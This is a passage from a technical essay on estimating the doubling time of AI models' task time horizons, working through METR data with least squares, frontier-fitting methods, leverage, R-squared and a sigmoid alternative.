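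An error of 0.5 doublings is realistic for a single horizon estimate. METR's 95% intervals in TH1.1 for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each span about 2.1 doublings, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.54. Errors are larger for some later models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.93. If the errors in the example grew from 0.5 to 0.93 doublings as the field grew, the apparent doubling time would fall to 109 days.

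It is less clear that the number of near-tied models has grown so much. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in their 2025 data lay within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress or, by their conversion, about one doubling of the time horizon. The ten models are close but not tied, and the weakest would need a lot of luck to rank first.

On Epoch AI's index, no other model was within two points of the leader, GPT-4, at the end of 2023. In mid-August 2026, three models were within two points of the leader, Claude Fable 5. Growth from one model to four adds as much bias as growth from 2 to 10, because the expected maximum rises fastest when there are few models. Over the 32 months between those dates, with independent errors of 0.5 doublings, that bias would make a true doubling time of 131 days look like 122.

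But the number of near ties rises and falls. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it led every earlier model by more than two points, so the frontier was back to a single model. The bias in a trend therefore depends on whether several models were nearly tied when its first and last records were set.

### Errors that models share

These calculations assume that the error in one model's horizon is independent of the error in another's. But METR tests the models on the same tasks, and Kwa and colleagues report that the errors are highly correlated. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to choose tasks that were easy for AI, all the horizons would be too long. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

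A shared error can't help one model overtake another. If ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, only the part that differs between models affects which one comes first, and that part has a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ). The bias shrinks by the same factor. In the example of a field that grows from 2 to 10, with s at 0.5 doublings:

| Correlation between errors | Model-specific error | False progress over two years | Apparent doubling time |
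|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 doublings | 0.49 doublings | 120 days |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 123 days |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 126 days |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 127 days |

METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 gives a rough estimate of the shared and model-specific parts of the error. METR re-measured five of the ten 2025 models on the new suite, and all five horizons rose, by 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11% for Opus 4.5, 18% for Opus 4, 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5. The average rise, which is the shared part, was 0.30 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.21 doublings. With a model-specific error of 0.21, the apparent doubling time in the example would be about 126 days. This estimate of the error may be too low, because the two suites share many tasks and an entirely new suite would probably change the ranking more.

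Errors in the human completion times barely changed the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but some other errors affect one model much more than the rest. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest on the chart, fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR thought the high scores were legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

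The record holder gained the most from a handful of tasks, as we would expect from the winner's curse. One case can't show how common this is. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6 would probably still have set a record, since Opus 4.5's horizon was about 5 hours, but the lead would have been much smaller.

Correlated errors also make it hard to tell which records are real. In the comparison of the ten 2025 models, only two remained when a record's whole interval had to lie above the last clear record. That requirement is too strict because much of each interval comes from the choice of tasks, which helps or hurts both models being compared. A better test would draw a random set of tasks, calculate both models' horizons on it, and repeat this many times to see how often the newer model has the longer horizon. METR's published intervals can't be used for this test because METR resamples the tasks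 separately for each model.

On this evidence, the winner's curse probably shortens a doubling time of 131 days by only a few days. It matters more in a short series, where a false gain of about a quarter of a doubling is a larger share of total growth. At 131 days per doubling, true growth over six months is only 1.4 doublings, so an extra 0.24 would make the doubling time look like 112 days.

### Models that nobody has measured

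An inclusion rule can only select from models that have scores. METR prioritizes models that matter for its work on the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes measures others for research or out of curiosity. In 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon.

Epoch AI's index suggests which of those gaps matter. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 and a test version of Grok 4.3 scored 149.2, when the best available model scored 158.6, so neither was likely to set a record. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, just above the previous best, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, set a clear record at 161.7. A trend fitted only to record-setting models therefore loses little from the first two gaps but may be missing a data point because of the third.

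Leaving out one model at the end of a short series can greatly change the estimated doubling time. If METR had not tested Opus 4.5, the remaining six records in the 2025 comparison would give a doubling time of 179 days instead of 147.

Even models that METR does measure can be added to its chart late. METR first chooses the software that lets the model use tools, then runs the model six times on each task and checks for runs in which it cheated. METR says this usually takes at least one to two weeks, but it added Gemini 3 Pro to the chart on 3 February 2026, eleven weeks after the model came out on 18 November 2025, and GPT-5.2 took eight weeks. At 131 days per doubling, eleven weeks is 0.6 of a doubling, so the right-hand end of the chart can look flatter than it will once the missing models are added.

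Unreleased models are also missing from the data. METR tests some of them but publishes a time horizon only after the model is public, and Kinniment and colleagues also report on public models. Because models exist before they are released, the public frontier is always behind what developers have. This delay shifts the trend line later, and if the delay changes over time, it also changes the slope. For example, if companies cut the time between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to three over two years, the releases in those two years would contain 27 months of progress. A doubling time of 131 days in the labs would then appear as about 116 days in public.

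### Which date to use

Analysts also need a rule for choosing each model's date. Kwa and colleagues use the date a lab first publicly announced the model. An analyst interested in how fast research moves might prefer the date training finished, but companies often don't publish it. Someone studying the effects on users would want the date people could first use the model.

A model's announcement and release dates can be months apart. OpenAI first presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In TH1.1, the horizon rose by 1.4 doublings from o3 to Opus 4.5. The doubling time is 158 days if counted from o3's release and 242 days if counted from its first presentation. The April date fits METR's measurement better because METR tested the released version. A longer series with more models would be much less sensitive to a single date.

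The date a dataset gives a model can differ from the one in the model's name. For example, Epoch AI dates a model it calls "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" to 25 January 2024, at least eight weeks later.

Kwa and colleagues at METR could not test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI no longer offered them. They instead tested the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted the results at the original models' release dates. If the replacements were better than the originals, the time horizons measured for these early models are too long and the measured growth since then is too slow.

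### An earlier dispute about training compute

Researchers disagreed about a frontier trend before time horizons existed. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated how fast the computing power used to train AI models was growing. Kwa and colleagues summarize the OpenAI estimate as a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. For later growth, they cite a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, which gives a doubling time of 6 to 10 months. OpenAI's estimate is equivalent to 11.5-fold growth per year, and the later range to between 2.3-fold and 4-fold.

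The two studies chose different models. OpenAI looked at the largest training runs, from AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much computing power as AlexNet. That is 18.2 doublings in about five years, or 3.3 months per doubling, so the two end points alone almost reproduce the published figure. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much computing power, the same calculation would give 4 months.

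Sevilla and colleagues collected a broader set of important systems and divided them into ordinary systems and very large ones. The training compute of ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. The very large models appeared in late 2015, using 10 to 100 times more compute, and their compute then doubled about every ten months. If a trend line starts with ordinary systems and ends with very large ones, the jump between the groups looks like steady growth. Over six years, doubling every six months gives 12 doublings, and a jump of 10 to 100 times adds another 3.3 to 6.6. The combined line would double every 3.9 to 4.7 months, which is faster than either group and not far from OpenAI's estimate.

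The periods and the data also differed, so the grouping may not explain the whole gap. But the same problem arises in Epoch AI's capability trends, where reasoning models start a new, higher series. A forecaster who expects new kinds of model to keep arriving at the same rate should fit one line through both groups, as the envelope forecasters of the 1960s did. A forecaster who thinks the jump to reasoning models was a single event should fit the newer group alone.

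## Fitting the line, with a worked example on eight models

Once the models are chosen, the analyst has to decide how the line should run through them. Most analysts use least squares, which gives the average path of the chosen models. Other methods aim for the top of the points, and their doubling times can be quite different. Eight models from METR's TH1.1 results are enough to work through a fit by hand and to compare the methods:

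| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | Days since GPT-4 (x) | log₂ of horizon (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 14 Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 0 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 6 Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 237 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 min | 426 | 2.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 60 min | 713 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 121 min | 764 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 min | 800 | 6.66 |
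| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 214 min | 877 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 320 min | 986 | 8.32 |

The example uses eight of the 14 models METR measured for TH1.1, because METR published their horizons in one place. METR gives GPT-4o's horizon only to the nearest minute. Every model on the list except Claude Opus 4 had a longer horizon than all the models above it.

### Least squares by hand

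For a straight line y = a + bx, the least-squares values of a and b come from a formula. If x̄ is the average date and ȳ the average logarithm, then

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

a = ȳ − b x̄

where Σ means "add up over all the models". The average date in the example is day 600.4, in early November 2024, and the average logarithm is 5.19, which corresponds to 36.5 minutes. The sums are (totals from unrounded figures):

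| Model | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product | (x − x̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −600.4 | −3.38 | 2,031.2 | 360,450 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | −363.4 | −3.34 | 1,214.6 | 132,041 |
| GPT-4o | −174.4 | −2.87 | 500.2 | 30,407 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 112.6 | 0.72 | 80.7 | 12,684 |
| o3 | 163.6 | 1.73 | 282.8 | 26,773 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 199.6 | 1.47 | 293.0 | 39,850 |
| GPT-5 | 276.6 | 2.55 | 705.6 | 76,521 |
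| Claude Opus 4.5 | 385.6 | 3.13 | 1,207.5 | 148,707 |
| Total | | | 6,315.6 | 827,434 |

The slope is 6,315.6 / 827,434 = 0.00763 doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1 / 0.00763 = 131 days. The height of the line on day 0 is 5.19 − 0.00763 × 600.4 = 0.61, which corresponds to 2^0.61 = 1.5 minutes.

The line can then be compared with the measurements:

| Model | Measured horizon | Horizon on the line | Distance above (+) or below (−) the line |
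|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.5 min | +1.20 doublings |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 min | 5.3 min | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 5 min | 15 min | −1.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 66 min | −0.14 |
| o3 | 121 min | 87 min | +0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 min | 105 min | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 158 min | +0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 281 min | +0.19 |

The squares of these distances add up to 4.61. The squared distances from the average logarithm add up to 52.81, so R-squared is 1 − 4.61/52.81 = 0.91.

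The example uses horizons from January 2026, before METR corrected a fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. If the horizons of all five 2025 models fell by the full 20% and those of the three older models did not change, the doubling time would be 139 days instead of 131.

### The average path of the records

The distances above and below a least-squares line always cancel out, so some models have to lie above it, as four of the eight do in this example. If someone uses the line to estimate the best AI can do, their estimate will be too low on about half of the release dates.

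On other days the error tends to go the other way, because the best available score doesn't change between records. On 23 February 2025, the best horizon on this list was still GPT-4o's 5 minutes, while the line had reached 66 minutes. An analyst who cares about what users could get on an ordinary day could instead fit a line to the best horizon available on each day. Between the releases of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, that line doubles every 150 days. The fit includes all 287 days when GPT-4o held the record but gives no weight to Opus 4.5, which arrived on the last day.

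Least squares also treats the two axes differently, measuring distances vertically, in doublings. A forecaster who wants to know when the horizon will reach some length could instead fit the date as a function of the score, which multiplies the doubling time by R-squared and shortens it from 131 days to 120. The vertical version suits this problem better because release dates are known to the day and horizons only to within a factor of about two.

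Kwa and colleagues use ordinary least squares to fit a line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. Analysts fit other AI trends the same way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits straight lines to the logarithms of several quantities and finds that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, while their number of parameters doubled every 8.9 months.

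### Giving precise measurements more weight

Ordinary least squares treats every horizon as equally reliable. Weighted least squares gives each model a weight w and minimizes

Σ w(y − a − bx)²

The usual weight is 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the model's measurement error, so a model with half the error counts four times as much.

METR's 95% intervals can supply the errors. On the logarithmic scale, o3 has the narrowest interval of the eight, from 74 to 201 minutes, or 1.4 doublings. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has the widest, at 2.2 doublings, so o3 gets about 2.4 times as much weight. Weighting all eight models this way gives a doubling time of 127 days instead of 131. Kwa and colleagues likewise report that switching between weighted and ordinary least squares made little difference to their trend.

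The weights would matter more in a series that runs into 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's interval spans 3.6 doublings, so it would get about a sixth of o3's weight, although it had the longest horizon on METR's chart in March 2026. Such a low weight is reasonable if measurement error is the main reason models fall off the line. But some models are better or worse than the trend at their release, and measuring them more precisely wouldn't bring them closer to it. The usual remedy is to add the variance of this real scatter to s² for every model, which makes the weights more equal. For these eight models, that would move the estimated doubling time back toward 131 days.

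No choice of weights can correct the errors that the models share because METR tests them on the same tasks.

### Lines along the top of the points

Three other methods estimate the frontier itself. Economists developed them largely to study firms. A firm's frontier is the most it could produce with given inputs, and most firms fall short of it. The methods also apply to AI models, with time as the input and the logarithm of the horizon as the output.

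**Quantile regression.** Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced this method in 1978. The analyst chooses a quantile τ between 0 and 1, and the method minimizes

τ × (total distance of the points above the line) + (1 − τ) × (total distance of the points below it)

At τ = 0.5, the fit gives equal weight to distances above and below the line, and about half the points lie above it. At τ = 0.9, a point above the line gets nine times the weight of a point the same distance below, so the line moves up until about a tenth of the points are above it.

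A tenth of eight models is less than one model, so the line for τ = 0.9 can't leave any model above it. It goes through the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and through GPT-5, and gives a doubling time of 148 days. With a dozen models, no model can be above the line at any quantile above 11/12, or about 0.92. Lower quantiles allow a point or two above the line, but the result still depends on very few models. At τ = 0.75, the line goes through GPT-4 and o3 and gives 149 days. At τ = 0.5, it goes through the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and through Opus 4.5 and gives 116 days.

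The τ = 0.5 line is often recommended when a few points are far from the rest, because fitting it doesn't involve squaring the distances. Here it passes two doublings below the first GPT-4, while the least-squares line misses that model by 1.2 doublings. Whether the τ = 0.5 line is an improvement depends on whether the first GPT-4 is an outlier or the true start of the series, and eight points are too few to tell.

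**The boundary line.** This is the upper envelope in its simplest form. The analyst looks for the straight line that has no model above it and the least total slack, which is the sum of the gaps between the line and the models below it:

minimize Σ(a + bx − y), with a + bx ≥ y for every model

Dennis Aigner and S. F. Chu fitted production functions with constraints like these in 1968. For n models, the sum of the gaps between the line and the models equals n(a + b x̄) − Σy. Since n and Σy are fixed, minimizing the sum means minimizing a + b x̄, the line's height at the average date, day 600. The method therefore picks the line that is lowest at day 600 without passing below any model. That line passes through one model from before day 600 and one from after.

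Those two models are again GPT-4 and GPT-5. The horizon doubled 5.93 times in the 877 days between them, or once every 148 days. The line passes just above o3 (126 minutes, compared with a measured 121) and above Opus 4.5 (357 minutes, compared with a measured 320).

The boundary line has a longer doubling time than the least-squares line here because it starts at GPT-4's measured 3.5 minutes, while the least-squares line starts at 1.5 minutes. The boundary line does not always have the longer doubling time. In the three-model example with GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, it gave 151 days and least squares gave 155.

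The boundary line is set by only two models, so GPT-4o could have had any horizon up to 25 minutes without changing the result. An error in either of those two models, however, directly changes the slope. METR's interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Moving its horizon from the low end to the high end, with the other models unchanged, raises the least-squares doubling time from 118 days to 144 and the boundary line's from 122 days to 177.

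The method also treats every measured horizon as exact, although models whose horizons were measured too high by chance are the most likely to end up on the boundary. Least squares through record models has the same problem, but it at least averages the errors across all of those models.

Data envelopment analysis, which Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes introduced in 1978, fits a boundary made of several straight segments. In the example, this boundary would rise with a doubling time of 148 days up to GPT-5 and 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. In its usual form, the method only allows the boundary to bend downward, so it can show an apparent slowdown, as it does here, but never a speedup. That makes it a poor choice for testing whether growth has changed pace.

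**Stochastic frontier analysis.** Two groups published this method independently in 1977. One was Aigner, Knox Lovell and Peter Schmidt, and the other was Wim Meeusen and Julien van den Broeck. The model is

y = a + bx + v − u

Here a + bx is the frontier, and v is measurement error, which can be positive or negative. The last term, u, is the amount by which a model falls short of what its developer could have achieved at that date, so it is never negative. A lucky score can land above the frontier without raising it, because v can account for the excess.

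In principle this method fits the problem better than the others, since AI scores contain both luck (v) and real shortfalls (u), but the two are hard to tell apart. The method separates them by checking whether the distances from the line have a long tail on the lower side, as they do when some models fall far short and none are far ahead. The analyst has to estimate four quantities (a, b and the typical sizes of v and u), and the evidence for u comes almost entirely from the shape of that tail.

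A simple measure of lopsidedness is the sum of the cubed distances from the least-squares line. For the eight models it is −1.9, which suggests a tail on the lower side. But GPT-4o alone contributes −3.6 and the first GPT-4 contributes +1.7, so the evidence for a frontier above the average line depends mostly on two models. A common shortcut is to keep the least-squares slope, and therefore the 131-day doubling time, and raise the line by the estimated average shortfall, which is 0.8 doublings. For the five record models since 2024, the sum is slightly positive, so the usual estimation procedure tends to set u to zero and return the least-squares line unchanged.

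With about a dozen points, quantile regression at a high quantile, the boundary line and stochastic frontier analysis are all fragile. Least squares is the safest method, provided readers remember that it gives an average. The other three are better suited to a large set that includes many ordinary models, such as the 179 behind Ho and colleagues' index. In a set that size, several models lie above a high-quantile line and the shortfalls have a visible distribution, so the analyst could fit all the models and might not need a record rule. Stochastic frontier analysis makes less sense for record models alone, because the record rule has already removed most of the models with a large u.

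### How far each choice moves the result

| Models in the fit | Method | Doubling time | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Least squares | 131 days | 0.91 |
| Records only (without Opus 4) | Least squares | 131 days | 0.91 |
| All eight | Weighted least squares | 127 days | |
| All eight | Quantile regression, τ = 0.5 | 116 days | |
| All eight | Boundary line, or quantile regression at τ = 0.9 | 148 days | |
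| Records from 2024 on | Least squares | 90 days | 0.97 |
| Records from 2024 on, without GPT-4o | Least squares | 120 days | 0.93 |
| Records from 2024 on, without Opus 4.5 | Least squares | 81 days | 0.99 |

Removing Opus 4, the only model that didn't set a record, changes the doubling time by less than half a day because its horizon was almost exactly on the line. As in the comparison of the ten 2025 models, METR had mostly measured leading models, so counting only record-setting models excludes few of those measured.

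The fitting method affects the doubling time more than the rule does here. Switching from least squares to the boundary line adds 17 days to it. Which models are at the ends of the series matters most. Among the records from 2024 on, removing GPT-4o lengthens the doubling time from 90 days to 120, which lowers growth from about 16-fold a year to about 8-fold. Removing Opus 4.5 instead shortens it to 81 days, or 23-fold growth a year.

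### Leverage

The formula for the slope explains why the ends matter so much. Each model's score enters the slope multiplied by x − x̄, its distance in time from the average date. Models near the average date have almost no effect on the slope, while models far from it have a large one. Statisticians measure this with a quantity called leverage:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

If a model's score rises by one doubling, the fitted line at that model's date rises by h doublings, where h is the model's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and for a straight line the leverages of all the models add up to 2, so the average among eight models is 0.25. A model with leverage close to 1 almost entirely determines the line's height at its own date.

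Leverage depends only on the dates. A model with high leverage can do no harm if its score is in line with the others, and a model with a strange score does little harm to the slope if it sits in the middle. What changes the slope is high leverage together with a score that the rest of the data wouldn't have predicted. Leaving out one model at a time shows both effects:

| Model left out | Leverage in the eight-model fit | Doubling time without it |
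|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.56 | 104 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.28 | 137 days |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 138 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 131 days |
| o3 | 0.16 | 133 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.17 | 131 days |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 134 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30 | 133 days |

Dropping the first GPT-4 shortens the doubling time by almost four weeks, while dropping any other single model changes it by no more than a week. The boundary line changes even more. Without the first GPT-4, it rests on the November 2023 version and o3, and its doubling time falls from 148 days to 104.

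METR also tested the first GPT-4 with older software than it used for most of the other models. It ran GPT-4 on the new tasks before the model was withdrawn, and couldn't repeat the test with the new software. This probably made little difference. METR tested GPT-4o on the new tasks with both versions and got a horizon of 6 minutes with the old software and 5 with the new. If the old software inflated the first GPT-4's horizon by the same proportion, the corrected horizon would be 2.9 minutes and the eight-model doubling time would be 128 days.

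### GPT-4o in the fit from 2024 on

In the eight-model fit, GPT-4o has a leverage of only 0.16, although it lies further from the line than any other model. When the series starts in 2024, it becomes the first point, and the other four records all come from 2025. The average date moves to early April 2025. GPT-4o is 327 days before it, and the next most distant model, Opus 4.5, is 233 days after it. GPT-4o's leverage is now

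1/5 + 327.2² / 178,315 = 0.80

That leaves 1.20 for the other four models together, and Opus 4.5 has 0.50 of it.

The fitted line gives 6.2 minutes for GPT-4o, only 0.3 doublings above the measured 5, so an analyst checking for outliers would not flag it. But the line through the other four models, extended back to May 2024, gives 14 minutes, which is 1.5 doublings above GPT-4o's score. Including GPT-4o pulls the line four fifths of the way down to that score, leaving a gap of only 0.3 doublings. Leaving a model out and refitting is therefore a better test than measuring its distance from a line fitted with it included.

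The same test works at the other end of the line. The line fitted to the four records from GPT-4o to GPT-5, when extended to November 2025, gives 640 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR measured 320 minutes, half the predicted value. Including Opus 4.5 in the fit lowers the end of the line and lengthens the doubling time from 81 days to 90.

The five-model doubling time depends heavily on GPT-4o, so error in measuring that model's horizon matters. METR's interval for the horizon on the new tasks and software runs from 3 to 10 minutes. The doubling time would be 81 days at 3 minutes and 108 days at 10. Even rounding the horizon to the nearest minute affects the result, since 4.5 minutes gives 88 days and 5.5 minutes gives 92.

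GPT-4o's horizon also falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. They use GPT-4o to illustrate the problem, and their flexible curve follows its success rates more closely than the straight-line version does. The horizon grew 64-fold, or six doublings, between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4o's 5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 accounts for 3.6 of those doublings, 2.6 of them below 30 minutes. A large part of the growth behind the 90-day figure may therefore reflect only a modest improvement in the models.

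More models between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would reduce GPT-4o's influence on the fitted line. METR has TH1.1 results for four models released in that gap: the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and o1. Leverage depends only on release dates, not horizons, and adding these four lowers GPT-4o's leverage from 0.80 to 0.32. METR's own fit from 2024 on, which uses a fuller list of models, gives a doubling time of 89 days. That is some evidence that GPT-4o's low score was not a fluke, and it makes 90 days more believable than the 120 days found without GPT-4o.

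## What a high R-squared shows and which curves it leaves open

The least-squares line through the eight models has an R-squared of 0.91. For METR's longer series, Kwa and colleagues report at least 0.96 for an exponential fit to 11 frontier models released since 2019, and later analyses quote 0.98. Values this high rule out some patterns, such as a horizon that rises and falls repeatedly, but they are weak evidence that the growth rate has been constant.

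### Any steady rise looks straight

A series of record scores can only go up, and a straight line fits most such series well, including ones that are clearly speeding up or slowing down.

Suppose the models are spread evenly over some period, with the date x running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and the logarithm of the horizon, y, rises as x². Growth then accelerates the whole way. For a straight line, R-squared is the squared correlation between x and y:

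R² = cov(x, y)² / (var(x) × var(y))

The average of xⁿ over the period is 1/(n + 1), which is all the calculation needs:

var(x) = 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12

var(y) = 1/5 − (1/3)² = 4/45

cov(x, y) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/12

R² = (1/12)² / (1/12 × 4/45) = 15/16, or about 0.94

The slope of the fitted line is cov(x, y)/var(x), which is 1, while the curve's own slope at the end of the period is 2. An analyst who reports the line's doubling time is therefore reporting twice the current one. The same calculation works for other curves:

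| How the logarithm of the horizon rises | R-squared of a straight line | Actual doubling time at the end, if the line's is 212 days |
|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 1.00 | 212 days |
| At a rate that doubles halfway through | 0.97 | 159 days |
| As the square root of time (slowing) | 0.96 | 339 days |
| As the square of time (accelerating) | 0.94 | 106 days |
| In one jump halfway through, with no other progress | 0.75 | no growth |

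These curves have no measurement error. Real points also scatter, which usually lowers R-squared further, so a value of 0.96 could come from a gentle bend with little scatter or a straight line with more.

### Window length, measurement error and prediction

R-squared also rises with the length of the period, even if the models lie no closer to the line. If the line climbs G doublings over the period and the models scatter around it with a standard deviation of s doublings, then for evenly spread models

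R² ≈ (G²/12) / (G²/12 + s²)

With a doubling time of 131 days and a scatter of 0.5 doublings, R-squared is about 0.72 over one year of data, 0.91 over two, 0.98 over four and 0.99 over six. The typical model is off the line by the same factor in every case. The higher R-squared of the trend since 2019 is therefore not a good reason to prefer it to the trend since 2024.

The calculation treats every horizon as exact, but METR's intervals for the eight models are 1.4 to 2.2 doublings wide. Error that the models share, however, doesn't push any of them off the line. A better measurement can lower R-squared. TH1.1 has twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as TH1, but when METR replaced TH1 horizons with TH1.1 values wherever it had them, R-squared fell slightly, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

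R-squared also doesn't measure how well a line predicts later models. The line through the four record-setting models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 has an R-squared of 0.99, but it predicted twice the time horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

### METR's case for the exponential

Besides R-squared, METR's argument draws on the poor fit of two other curves that Kwa and colleagues tried. One was linear, with the horizon gaining the same number of minutes every year, and the other was hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date.

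The eight-model example shows why the linear curve fails. A straight line fitted to the horizons in minutes, rather than to their logarithms, has an R-squared of 0.67 and gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of minus 60 minutes.

A simple hyperbola has the form

h = A / (T − t)

where T is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The horizon doubles each time the remaining time, T − t, halves. On METR's trend, the horizon doubled about 10.4 times in the six years between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the remaining time would have had to shrink by a factor of about 1,350. A hyperbola through the trend's two ends would have reached infinity within two days of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025.

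That rules out only the simplest hyperbola. Raising T − t to a higher power gives a curve that still reaches infinity but bends much more gently, and can be almost indistinguishable from an exponential over a few years. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out in detail. A quantity A is exponential if it grows at a rate proportional to A, and reaches infinity at a finite date if the rate is proportional to A². If the rate is proportional to A log A, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but A stays finite at every date. A shortening doubling time therefore doesn't imply that the horizon is about to become infinite.

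Kwa and colleagues considered curves with more parameters, including an S-shaped logistic curve and a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. They didn't fit them because the two-parameter exponential already described the 11 points so well that more parameters would probably overfit, matching chance features of these particular models. This is a good reason to use the exponential for a short forecast, but it isn't evidence that the exponential is the true curve, because a double exponential with a small enough bend would fit the same points at least as well.

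Kwa and colleagues don't expect the exponential to hold in the long run if AI keeps improving. An AI that could complete every task human experts can, however long, at the required success rate would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential before anyone built such a system. An infinite horizon wouldn't make the AI arbitrarily capable, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that time horizons can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same.

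### A sigmoid with its turning point in 2025

The most direct challenge to the exponential came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026. They took the 15 TH1 models that METR had labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid, the same S-shape as the logistic function:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

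Here γ is a ceiling that the horizon approaches but never passes. Growth is almost exponential at first, then roughly linear, and it slows after the turning point, where the horizon is half of γ. Ge and colleagues found a turning point of 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past. They presented this result as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and accepted that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

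They don't state the ceiling, but the turning point nearly determines it. The best TH1 horizon in June 2025 was o3's 94 minutes, and Grok 4 reached 109 minutes in July. Among sigmoids that turn on 6 June, the one that best fits the TH1 horizons has a ceiling of about 215 minutes, or 3.6 hours.

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The sigmoid scored 27, a typical miss of 5 minutes, and METR's exponential scored 340, a typical miss of 18. But METR had fitted its line to the logarithms, which doesn't minimize errors in minutes. An exponential fitted directly to the minutes would score roughly 90. The sigmoid still fits better, though it has three parameters and the exponential has two.

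Measuring errors in minutes also gives the early models almost no weight. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds 299 to the sum of squares, while missing the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by 100% adds only 29. The best-fitting sigmoid gives that model a horizon of about 20 seconds, which is four doublings too low and would be a very poor fit on METR's logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves were built to minimize different errors and were tested on the same data they were fitted to.

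METR's objection to fitting a logistic curve is that its early part looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. A little algebra shows how little the early data reveal. If E is the exponential that the sigmoid follows at the start, and C is the ceiling, then

h = E / (1 + E/C)

While E is far below C, the ceiling has almost no effect on h. Doubling C delays the turning point by one doubling time and leaves the early curve practically unchanged. The sigmoid's shortfall below the exponential is log₂(1 + E/C) doublings:

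| Date, in doubling times of the early exponential | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 3 before the turning point | 0.17 doublings |
| 2 before | 0.32 |
| 1 before | 0.58 |
| At the turning point | 1.00 |
| 1 after | 1.58 |
| 2 after | 2.32 |

A single model's horizon has a standard error of about half a doubling. The slowdown is smaller than that until shortly before the turning point, so an analyst can't see it, but two doubling times after the turning point it is easy to see. METR's objection therefore applies to forecasting a distant ceiling, but less to the curve Ge and colleagues fitted, which had supposedly already passed its turning point and so made a precise prediction about the next models.

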